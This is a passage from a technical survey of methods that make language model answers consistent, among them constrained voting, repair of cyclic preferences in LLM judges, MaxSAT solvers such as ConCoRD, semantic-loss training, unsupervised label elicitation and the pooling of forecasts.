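The more consistent set of answers was much less accurate even before the repair. The repair made both sets fully consistent but did not make either more accurate.

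All of the loss came from recall. When asked one question at a time, the model accepted more than one relation for 16,211 of the 27,540 pairs. This raised recall, because several guesses are more likely than one to include the correct relation. The repair had to leave one label on each pair, so it deleted many correct labels along with the wrong ones. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from the one-label rule, which Eirew and colleagues' runs already followed, rather than from transitivity.

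Precision did not change, so the repair showed no sign of picking out the correct labels. It had little information for choosing between labels, because Kougia and colleagues gave every relation that the model accepted a weight of 1 and every other relation 0.2. If the model accepted both "before" and "includes", the two had equal weight. Eirew and colleagues used five runs, so they can distinguish a label that all five gave from one that only three gave.

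The two studies also used different models and texts, and no experiment tests these explanations separately. Kougia and colleagues' published rules may also have an error. They list "includes" as its own reverse, but if A includes B, then B *is included* in A. If their program used that list, it enforced a false constraint.

### Diagrams built from several drafts

Constrained voting also works for structures other than timelines. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, had language models turn text into flowcharts, taxonomies and small programs. Their method, AbsCon, produces ten drafts, matches the corresponding parts and calculates the share P(a) of drafts that contain each part a. It then chooses the parts that maximize the sum of

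x(a) log P(a) + (1 − x(a)) log(1 − P(a)),

where x(a) is 1 if the final diagram includes part a and 0 if it doesn't. Without constraints, the best choice is to include every part that appears in more than half of the drafts, which is a majority vote. The constraints then exclude invalid diagrams. A taxonomy, for example, must have one root and no loops, and every other concept must have exactly one parent.

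These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o:

| | Flowcharts: valid | Flowcharts: F1 | Taxonomies: valid | Taxonomies: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 95.4% | 75.2 | 78% | 59.2 |
| Majority vote on each part | 66.3% | 73.9 | 64% | 54.3 |
| AbsCon | 99.1% | 76.6 | 100% | 73.8 |

Voting on each part made the diagrams less valid and less accurate. Suppose four of the ten drafts place "whale" under "mammal", three under "sea animal" and three under "animal". No parent has a majority, so the vote leaves "whale" without one. AbsCon has to choose a parent to satisfy the constraint, and it picks "mammal" unless another constraint prevents it. This fits the taxonomy scores, where voting lowered recall from 52.8% to 43.4%, while AbsCon raised it to 69.2% with almost the same precision as voting.

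The programs answer questions about a picture, and a program that breaks the constraints fails to run. GPT-4o-mini answered 39% of the questions correctly with one draft and 69.7% with AbsCon. Discarding the failed drafts and voting on the remaining answers gave 65.3%. Most of the benefit here therefore came from filtering out broken drafts, which is much simpler than merging them.

### Counting the edits needed for consistency

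Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, measure how far a model's pairwise answers are from any consistent order. They ask about every pair of N items in both directions, which gives N(N − 1) answers. They then find an order that fits the answers well, count the answers that contradict it and divide by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2. A consistent model scores 0%. A model that always says the first-named event came first contradicts itself once on every pair and scores 100%.

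For a list of 20 historical figures, the score was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 56.1% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o scored only 1.1% on a list of recent figures. The scores are upper bounds because Lin and colleagues approximated the best order with a fast method. Finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every long list.

Lin and colleagues repair the answers in two ways. Their graph method draws an arrow for each answer and finds groups of items that the arrows connect in loops. Within each group, it ranks the items by their number of arrows and reverses the arrows that contradict the ranking. The other method gives each item a position x on a line. For each answer that i comes before j, it adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + x(i) − x(j)), which is zero only if i is at least one unit before j. It then moves the items step by step to reduce the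 total penalty.

The penalty method can't determine how to break an isolated cycle of three answers, because the three penalties always add up to at least 3 and all three ways of breaking the cycle reach that minimum. The choice then depends on other answers about the same items or on the random starting positions.

To test whether this repair recovers the truth, Lin and colleagues randomly reversed some of the pairwise relations between the correct positions of US states. The method recovered almost the whole order when few relations were reversed, and its error rate rose steadily as more were. Real errors aren't always random. Many of the models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. If a model reversed every such comparison, its answers would put the states in the opposite east-west order but be perfectly consistent, so no consistency repair would change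 them.

### Cyclic preferences of model judges

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers, two at a time. Because the judge makes each comparison separately, even a single judge can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Four studies measured how often this happens:

- Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared sets of three answers to the same instruction.
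- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, compared sets of four.
- Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, compared sets of ten answers to coding and math problems.
- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, counted the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group, instead of the share of sets that contain a cycle.

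For the first three, the last column gives the rate for a judge who decides every comparison by a coin toss.

| Study | Judge | Sets with a cycle | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o, math | 38% | over 99.9% |
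| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o, coding | 64% | over 99.9% |

The rates depend heavily on the number of answers, so GPT-4o's 64% doesn't mean it is a worse judge than GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to what coin tosses would give, while GPT-5.2's is far below that.

Yu and colleagues report a rate of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but they define a cycle more broadly. They record a tie if the judge's preference changes when the two answers swap places, and they treat a tie as a preference in both directions. If A beats B and C ties with both, all three answers count as cyclic. These judgments can still be consistent, because C may lie between A and B in quality and be hard to tell apart from either.

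Some cycles come from *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences for over 96% of the instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the judgments from both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than assigning the positions at random. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

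Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining cycles. Liu and colleagues treat them mainly as random errors, which repeated judgments would average out. Xu and colleagues found cycles even when swapping the order of the answers changed none of the preferences, and suggest that the judge weighs several hidden criteria. For example, a judge might prefer whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. If the answers rank A-B-C on accuracy, B-C-A on clarity and C-A-B on brevity, the judge's preferences form Condorcet's cycle, and repeating the comparisons won't remove it. Both explanations fit Xu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models were about equally good.

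### Effects on leaderboards

AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard, ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. If the judge's preferences are inconsistent, the ranking can depend on the choice of baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each of them in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. When two rankings were compared, an average of 61% of the models had the same position in both.

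These changes did not require cycles between models. After averaging over all the instructions, Xu and colleagues found no three models that beat each other in a circle, but the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

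As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compare every model with every other and fit a *Bradley-Terry model*, under which each model i has a strength β(i) and beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(j) − β(i))). The fitted strengths are numbers, so ranking by them can't produce a cycle. If every pair is compared equally often, the ranking follows total wins. In the example that opened this section, A has 8 pairwise wins, B has 7 and C has 6, which gives A-B-C again.

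The new ranking was closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and Kendall's rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. The new ranking requires many more comparisons, since 20 models form 190 pairs. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that compares a new model only with models of similar strength. It needs about log₂ M opponents to place the model on a leaderboard of M models, and it performed almost as well.

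### Merging judges and removing cycles

Hu and colleagues combine several judges' preferences before removing cycles. Each judge compares all pairs of answers, and each preference becomes a weighted arrow from the better answer to the worse one. The method adds up the judges' weights and looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle. It then ranks each answer by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

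Hu et al. and Liu et al. both use a shortcut from 1993 to choose which arrows to remove. It builds an order by repeatedly moving any unbeaten answer to the front and any answer with no wins to the back. If there is neither, it moves the answer with the most wins minus losses to the front. It then removes the arrows that point backward in the finished order. Small sets don't need the shortcut, because a computer can check every possible order. Eight answers, for example, have only 40,320.

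In their main test, Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question and used different judges to pick the best one.

| Judges and method | Coding score | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B alone | 61.0 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2-72B alone, cycles removed | 68.9 | 55.0 |
| Three small models, most pairwise votes | 66.2 | 53.7 |
| Three small models, merged arrows | 69.3 | 54.9 |
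| Three small models, merged arrows, cycles removed | 70.7 | 56.1 |

Removing cycles helped both the single judge and the panel. With this step, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters picked better answers than a judge about nine times as large as any one of them.

Hu and colleagues also proved that the method recovers the true preferences with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows, if the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time. The guarantee is weak for small panels. With ten answers in a strict order and judges who are wrong 30% of the time, it takes about 375 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of success under their formula. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, as the panels in the previous section did, so adding judges helps less than the theorem suggests.

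Liu and colleagues use cycle removal during training. A judge compares several answers from the model being trained, the method removes any cycles, and each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its losses. In two training experiments, this gave the best result on five of seven measures, though often by small margins. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.9 with cycle removal and 52.0 with rewards based on Elo ratings, each with an uncertainty of 1.1. A small gain is plausible because removing cycles changes nothing when the comparisons contain none.

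Yu and colleagues tried to make the judge more consistent. They collected preferences from Qwen2.5-Max, discarded the roughly 20% that conflicted with a cycle-free ranking, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. Compared with training on all the data, this cut the share of answers in cyclic groups from 64.3% to 50.5% but raised agreement with human evaluators by only 0.6 percentage points.

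## Yes/no answers about the same facts, repaired by a constraint solver

The constraints on a timeline follow from "before" being transitive, whatever the events are, but someone has to supply the constraints on ordinary facts. For example, Macaw, a question-answering model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?". A program can detect this contradiction only if it has a rule that sparrows must have whatever all birds have.

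*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a method in which one language model proposes answers with confidences, a second judges which answers entail or contradict each other, and a solver picks the set of answers that loses the least total weight. The models are very small by current standards, but any system that has a model write its own constraints has the same problems.

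### Weighted MaxSAT

The solver handles *weighted MaxSAT* (maximum satisfiability) problems. Each condition has a weight, and the solver looks for the truth values that minimize the total weight of the conditions they violate. Each of the model's answers is one condition, and its weight is the penalty for reversing that answer. A hard constraint has infinite weight.

Suppose a model accepts three statements about an animal in a photo: "it is a sparrow" with weight 0.9, "sparrows are birds" with weight 0.95, and "it is not a bird" with weight 0.6. The hard constraint is that they can't all be true.

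| Choice | Weight lost |
|---|---|
| Reject "it is a sparrow" | 0.9 |
| Reject "sparrows are birds" | 0.95 |
| Reject "it is not a bird" | 0.6 |
| Reject two or more | at least 1.5 |
| Accept all three | infinite |

The solver rejects "it is not a bird". Integer linear programs made the same kind of repair to timelines, and any weighted MaxSAT problem can be rewritten as an integer linear program.

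A *soft constraint* has a finite weight, so the solver may break it. If the constraint in the example had a weight of 0.5, accepting all three statements would incur the lowest total penalty, and the contradiction would remain. Soft constraints suit rules with exceptions, such as "birds can fly".

### BeliefBank's hand-checked rules

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tested Macaw on 12,525 simple facts about 85 animals and plants in *BeliefBank*, the forerunner of ConCoRD. Their 2,612 constraints came from people and public databases, and included implications ("if X is a dog, X has a tail") and exclusions ("if X is a bird, X is not a fish"). They also added weaker rules in the other direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail". Without these, a system could satisfy every implication by answering no to everything.

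Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of constraints the answers satisfied, counting only constraints whose "if" part the system accepted. They measured accuracy with the F1 score for "yes" answers, because most correct answers were "no". They also tried adding three of Macaw's earlier answers about the same animal or plant to the prompt.

| | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
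| Random earlier answers in the prompt | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| Most relevant earlier answers in the prompt | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| Constraint solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |

Combining the solver with relevant earlier answers raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6. The random earlier answers made Macaw more accurate but no more consistent.

Macaw's errors were mostly wrong yes answers, which were easy for the solver to correct. Macaw answered yes to about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of its yes answers were right. For example, it answered yes to whether a poodle is a bathroom. It also answered yes to whether a pine is a plant and whether a pine is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate". The benefit grew as Macaw answered more questions. After the first tenth of them, the solver had raised F1 by only 3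 points.

The reference answers probably make the repair look more accurate than it is. Kassner and colleagues labeled some facts by hand and derived the others from the same constraints that the solver enforced. Under a rule that birds can fly, for example, the derived answer to whether a penguin can fly would be yes, and a solver that enforced the rule would be marked correct for giving that answer.

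Many weak rules can also outweigh a strong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but also said that rats have tails and catch mice. Several constraints weakly linked these features to cats, and their combined weight made the solver conclude that a rat is a cat. Kassner and colleagues had already tuned the weights to prevent such errors. They used one weight for the implications and exclusions and another for the backward rules, and chose the pair that gave the best F1 on 1,072 facts about seven other animals and plants.

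### ConCoRD's inferred rules

ConCoRD replaces the hand-checked rules with relations detected by a *natural language inference* model, which estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Overturning a yes/no answer with confidence p carries a penalty of ln(p/(1 − p)), and breaking a relation detected with confidence q carries a penalty of ln(1/(1 − q)). To balance the two models, the solver multiplies the first penalty by β and the second by 1 − β, where β is a setting between 0 and 1.

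Suppose Macaw says with 90% confidence that an animal is a sparrow and with 60% confidence that it is not a bird. The inference model is 95% confident that "it is a sparrow" entails "it is a bird". With β = 0.8, the costs are:

- Change the answer on "bird": 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.32
- Keep both answers and break the relation: 0.2 × 3.00 = 0.60
- Change the answer on "sparrow": 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76

The solver changes the answer on "bird". If Macaw had been 70% confident that the animal was not a bird, changing that answer would have added a penalty of 0.68, and the solver would have left the contradiction in place.

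Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank facts with two sizes of Macaw. They also ran the solver with BeliefBank's own constraints.

| | Macaw alone | ConCoRD | BeliefBank's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large: F1 | 83.1 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Macaw-Large: consistency | 83.5% | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| Macaw-3B: F1 | 85.5 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
| Macaw-3B: consistency | 87.1% | 94.7% | 93.6% |

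The inferred constraints gave more accurate answers than the hand-checked ones for both models. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly following fixed rules. The scores cannot be compared directly with those of Kassner and colleagues because Macaw started from a much higher F1 here.

The second test used related questions about photos, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?". ConCoRD chose between each model's two most likely answers to every question. This raised accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% for the model LXMERT and from 78.4% to 80.4% for the model ViLT. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so the solver achieved less than a third of the possible improvement.

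### Wrong constraints and confident errors

On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD corrected 723 of Macaw-3B's answers and made 277 others wrong. On the photos, it improved 576 of LXMERT's answers and made 238 worse. More than a quarter of these changes were harmful in both tests.

A correct constraint can still spread an error. If the animal in the example is actually a bat, Macaw's answer about "sparrow" is wrong, but its answer that the animal is not a bird is right. The solver changes the right answer because Macaw is more confident in the wrong one, which leaves two mistakes instead of one. Mitchell and colleagues show a case among the photo questions where a confident wrong answer changed a correct one in this way.

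The inference model can also supply a false constraint. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) gives an example from a different system, in which ChatGPT rated the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10. ChatGPT gave one pair a 0 because one claim agreed with scientific knowledge and the other did not. But a true claim and a false one don't necessarily contradict each other. For example, "water boils at a lower temperature on mountains" doesn't rule out "the moon is made of cheese". If a solver used such a rating as a constraint, accepting the false claim would count as evidence against the true one.

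Mitchell and colleagues limit the damage with β and a second setting, λ, which discards relations the inference model detected with too little confidence. They set both to the values that gave the best results on separate questions with known answers.

| | β | λ |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank facts, Macaw-Large | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| BeliefBank facts, Macaw-3B | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Photos, LXMERT | 0.21 | 0.81 |
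| Photos, ViLT | 0.40 | 0.77 |

These settings differ greatly in how easily relations can overturn a confident answer. With the values for Macaw-3B, one relation detected with 99% confidence can overturn an answer whose confidence is up to about 75%, provided the answer at the other end of the relation stays fixed. Three such relations together can overturn an answer whose confidence is about 97%. With the values for LXMERT, a single relation can overturn an answer whose confidence is more than 99.9%.

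The choice of β mattered more than the choice of λ. Almost any λ worked well with a suitable β, but some values of β did not work well with any λ. So although ConCoRD needs no training, it needs known answers from the same kind of task to set β. Mitchell and colleagues used 123,746 questions to set β for the photos.

They also corrected a bias against statements with many consequences. Suppose "it is a bird" entails ten other statements and Macaw denies two of them. Accepting "it is a bird" breaks two relations, while rejecting it breaks none, because a false statement can have true or false consequences. Under the correction, a broken relation still gets the full penalty, but an unbroken relation now gets half the penalty unless both its statements are true. If all ten relations have the same confidence, rejecting "it is a bird" now adds the same penalty as breaking five relations. The correction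 raised Macaw-3B's F1 from 88.6 to 93.1, but it slightly lowered ViLT's accuracy with one of the two inference models tested.

### Negation, "and" and "or" in newer models

Larger models still give contradictory answers about simple facts. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* that Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?".

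Fact-checking benchmarks test for such contradictions systematically. The model reads relevant entries from a database of facts, then judges a statement p, its negation, and combinations such as "p and q" or "p or q". The answers are consistent if, for example, the model accepts "p and q" exactly when it accepts both p and q. On facts from the Freebase database, GPT-4o was consistent on 91% of negation pairs and 95% of simple "and" and "or" statements. When a statement mixed the two, as in "p and (q or r)", consistency fell to between 81% and 87%.

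A model can be highly consistent but inaccurate on these benchmarks. By one of De Morgan's laws, "not (p or q)" means the same as "not p and not q", so a consistent model must give both the same answer. Llama 2 13B did so every time because it called every statement true, but its accuracy was 25%.

Negation remains difficult for some 2026 models. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For every label, they asked whether it was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether one of the other two labels was correct. Qwen3.8-27B answered no to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, judging by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. When it wrote out probabilities instead, both answers fell on the same side of 50% in 57 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities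 instead of text, both answers fell on the same side in 32 pairs.

A solver could force each pair to contain one yes and one no by flipping the less confident answer. This works only if the less confident answer is usually the wrong one. Qwen's first-word answers were equally inconsistent whether or not it was confident, and it gave too little probability to the other two labels even when the question did not contain "not". Its errors are partly systematic, so the more confident "no" could easily be the wrong answer.

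Consistency checks also miss some misleading claims. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that people routinely draw conclusions that don't follow logically. For instance, most readers of "some patients survived" would conclude that some died, but a solver would find nothing to repair because the statement is also true if every patient survived.

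### Training on the constraints

A solver has to run every time the model answers a batch of questions. Calanzone and colleagues instead train the model to give consistent answers, using a penalty called the *semantic loss*. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy a constraint, calculated as if the answers were independent.

Suppose the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.6, and the constraint is that flowers are mortal. Only "flower but not mortal" breaks the constraint, and its probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The loss is −ln(1 − 0.36), or about 0.45. Raising the probability of "mortal" by one percentage point raises the chance that the constraint holds by 0.9 points, while lowering "flower" by one point raises it by only 0.4. Training therefore mainly raises "mortal". Here too,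 a confident error can make related answers wrong, and the changed weights then affect the model's later answers.

The constraint alone would also allow the model to deny that daffodils are flowers, so Calanzone and colleagues combine constraints with known facts. Their trained models outperformed models that relied on an external solver. With few training facts, they were also more accurate and consistent than models trained on the facts alone. The training carries over to similar facts, so a model that learns albatrosses can fly because they are birds should infer that cockerels can fly. It would also wrongly infer that penguins can fly unless the training data included the exception.

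The benefit of a semantic loss depends on how much the constraints restrict the answers. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), which had language models turn the rules of a task into logical formulas, the loss changed average F1 scores by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Sudoku puzzles, where each cell restricts many others, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. (Similar penalties for incoherent probabilities appear below, with the stock-return forecasts.)

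Training on correct answers can improve consistency without any explicit constraint. On the fact-checking benchmarks with "not", "and" and "or", training three small models on correctly labeled statements raised their average accuracy from 69% to 88% and their consistency from 74% to 88%. On "or" statements from one database, however, Gemma 2B's accuracy rose from 75% to 88% while its consistency fell from 98% to 87%.

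### Finding labels without an answer key

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use consistency constraints to produce training labels when no reliable human labels exist. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of true/false labels the score

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of the labels, each calculated with the other labeled examples in the prompt. Under the constraints, two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, B isn't better than A.

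Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. One says that honesty is more harmless than lying, another says the reverse, and the other two make the same opposing claims about writing correct code and hacking its tests. Four sets of labels satisfy the constraint that exactly one statement in each pair is true. Among these, mutual predictability is highest for the set in which honesty and correct code are the more harmless options, because that set fits the model's concept of harmlessness.

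The search starts with about eight random labels and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the other labels.
2. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination of the two and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Accept the change if it raises the total score. Otherwise, accept it with a probability that is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

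The second step is a small-scale repair of the kind a MaxSAT solver makes. It is needed because the penalty for contradictions is weak. Wen and colleagues usually started with α = 50, so raising the sum of log-probabilities by a few hundredths can outweigh a contradiction.

They then trained Llama 3 models on the labels and compared them with models trained on existing labels. They also tested CCS, a 2022 method that uses logical consistency but not mutual predictability to look for a true/false signal inside the model.

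| Accuracy on new examples | Existing labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is better? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The existing labels were the benchmarks' correct answers for math and claims, and single human judgments for the responses. ICM nearly matched the correct answers and did better than the human judgments.

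Most of the benefit comes from mutual predictability. The constraints mainly stop the search from giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. Without them, ICM was only moderately worse at judging claims, but it almost always did this when comparing responses.

ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: such methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data.

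For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues use a repair that takes less computation. In each group of linked examples, it keeps the label in which the model is most confident and changes the others to fit, so if that label is wrong, it still determines the rest of the group. They used this method to train a *reward model*, which scores an assistant's responses, from Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 unlabeled comparisons. The reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 high-quality human labels, but more accurate than one trained on 512.

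## Means and medians of forecasts: expert panels and crowds of language models

Merged numerical estimates can contradict each other, just as merged yes/no answers can. Dietrich and List (2026) describe three experts who estimate a country's productivity (output per worker), employment and GDP for a future year. All three accept that GDP equals productivity times employment, and each expert's estimates satisfy this constraint.

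| | Productivity | Employment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |
| Mean | €103,000 | 30 million | €3,016 billion |

The medians break the constraint because €106,000 times 26 million is €2,756 billion, not €2,900 billion. The means break it too, because €103,000 times 30 million is €3,090 billion, about €74 billion more than the mean GDP estimate.

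The medians fail because the productivity and employment figures come from expert 3, while the GDP figure comes from expert 1. The means fail because the constraint is a product. Expert 2 expects many workers with low productivity and expert 1 expects the reverse, which makes the mean of the products smaller than the product of the means. If the constraint were a sum, such as total sales = exports + domestic sales, the means would always satisfy it, but the medians might not.

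### The theorem for numerical estimates

List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes/no questions. Dietrich and List prove a similar result for estimates of any kind, using six conditions. Universality, collective rationality and anonymity carry over from the earlier theorem. *Issuewise independence* extends the independence condition from propositions to quantities, so the result for each quantity depends only on the estimates of that quantity. The other two conditions are new:

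- *Pairwise neutrality*: if the panel splits into two camps and one camp's estimates win, that camp would also win if the two camps traded estimates.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: the result stays the same if one expert gives up their own estimates and adopts the panel's.

No rule meets all six if the problem has a minimal contradictory set with more than two members. The GDP example has many such sets. In one of them, productivity of €100,000 per worker, 30 million workers and a GDP of €2,000 billion can't all be right, but any two of them can.

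The median violates only collective rationality. The mean also violates reinforcement monotonicity, because an expert who switches to the group's estimate can change that estimate. For example, if two experts estimate 10 and 20, the mean is 15, but if the first expert switches to 15, the mean moves to 17.5. Package voting and distance-based voting violate only issuewise independence.

Dietrich and List still judge that the median performs reasonably well overall. It needs only an ordering of the possible answers, so it works for grades or for "likely" and "unlikely", which have no mean. It also resists outliers and strategic reporting. Expert 1, who believes the productivity figure is €116,000, could raise the mean from €103,000 to that figure by reporting €155,000, but the median would stay at €106,000.

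The median can also find the truth. Suppose the experts err independently, and each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating the true value and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. Both can hold only if each expert sometimes gets the value exactly right, which is plausible for rounded figures. As the panel grows, the median then becomes almost certain to be exactly right. Contradictions also disappear, because the true values satisfy the constraint. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since experts share evidence that can mislead all of them. If misleading situations are possible but less common than helpful ones, accuracy still improves with panel size, but only up to a limit.

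One way to keep the median and avoid contradictions is to use it only when the experts' estimates fall in the same order, from low to high, on every quantity. The same expert is then in the middle each time, and the medians are that expert's consistent estimates. The GDP panel fails this test because expert 1 has the highest productivity estimate and the lowest employment estimate.

The other, premise-based way is to take the medians of some quantities and calculate the rest from them. The result depends on which quantities the panel treats as premises. With productivity and employment as premises, GDP is €2,756 billion. With employment and GDP as premises, employment stays at 26 million but productivity rises from €106,000 to about €111,500. In a complex system such as an economy, it may be unclear which quantities are basic.

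### Which averages keep probabilities coherent

The mean preserves coherence better for probabilities than for GDP. Every coherent probability forecast is a weighted average of possible worlds, and averaging several such forecasts gives another weighted average of possible worlds. The set of coherent forecasts is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains every average of its members, so the mean of coherent forecasts is also coherent.

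The median forecasts for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes may not sum to 1, even if each model's probabilities do. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and three models give them probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), the median is 0.5 for every candidate and the total is 1.5. The total can also be too low. If each model gives a different candidate 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, all three medians are 0.1 and the total is 0.3.

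The geometric mean of odds also fails when applied to each candidate separately. The table shows the results for two models that favor different candidates.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 1 |

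*Geometric pooling*, in the last row, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each candidate and then divides each mean by their total. The results always sum to 1, but candidate 3 gets 0.15 even though both models gave it 0.1. If the question had treated candidates 1 and 2 as a single outcome, both models would have given that outcome 0.9, and the pooled probability for candidate 3 would have been 0.1. The pooled probability of one outcome can therefore depend on how the others are grouped.

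Tests on isolated yes/no questions can't reveal these problems. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that geometric pooling and the geometric mean of odds are identical when there are only two outcomes. If each source gives an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, the median and the geometric mean of odds do too. If every source gives inflation above 4% a probability no higher than that of inflation above 3%, so do the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds.

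With three or more outcomes, only a weighted mean is safe. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, credit this theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). A short argument covers the case where the same rule D applies to every event. Let x be the list of probabilities that the sources give candidate 1, and y the list for candidate 2. Candidate 3 gets the remainder, so coherence requires

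D(x) + D(y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1.

The event "candidate 1 or 2 wins" has the probabilities x + y, so coherence also requires

D(x + y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). A rule with this property whose results stay between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum. If it also leaves unanimous forecasts unchanged, the weights add up to 1, so it is a weighted mean. With only two outcomes, the rule only has to satisfy D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1, which the median does.

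The weights must be the same for every event. If an operator trusted each model most on its own specialty, and so used model 1's forecast for candidate 1 and model 2's forecast for candidate 2, each candidate would get a probability of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Forecasters who answer only some questions cause the same problem, because they have a weight of zero on the questions they skip. The human panels in the next section had many such gaps.

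Trimming outliers also changes the models' weights from one event to the next. Suppose eight of ten models are certain that candidate 1 will win, one is certain of candidate 2 and one of candidate 3. Dropping the highest and lowest forecast for each candidate before averaging gives the three candidates probabilities of 0.875, 0 and 0.

### Pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1

Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, so some systems *extremize* the combined forecast by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. One method, *Platt scaling* with a fixed coefficient, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant such as √3.

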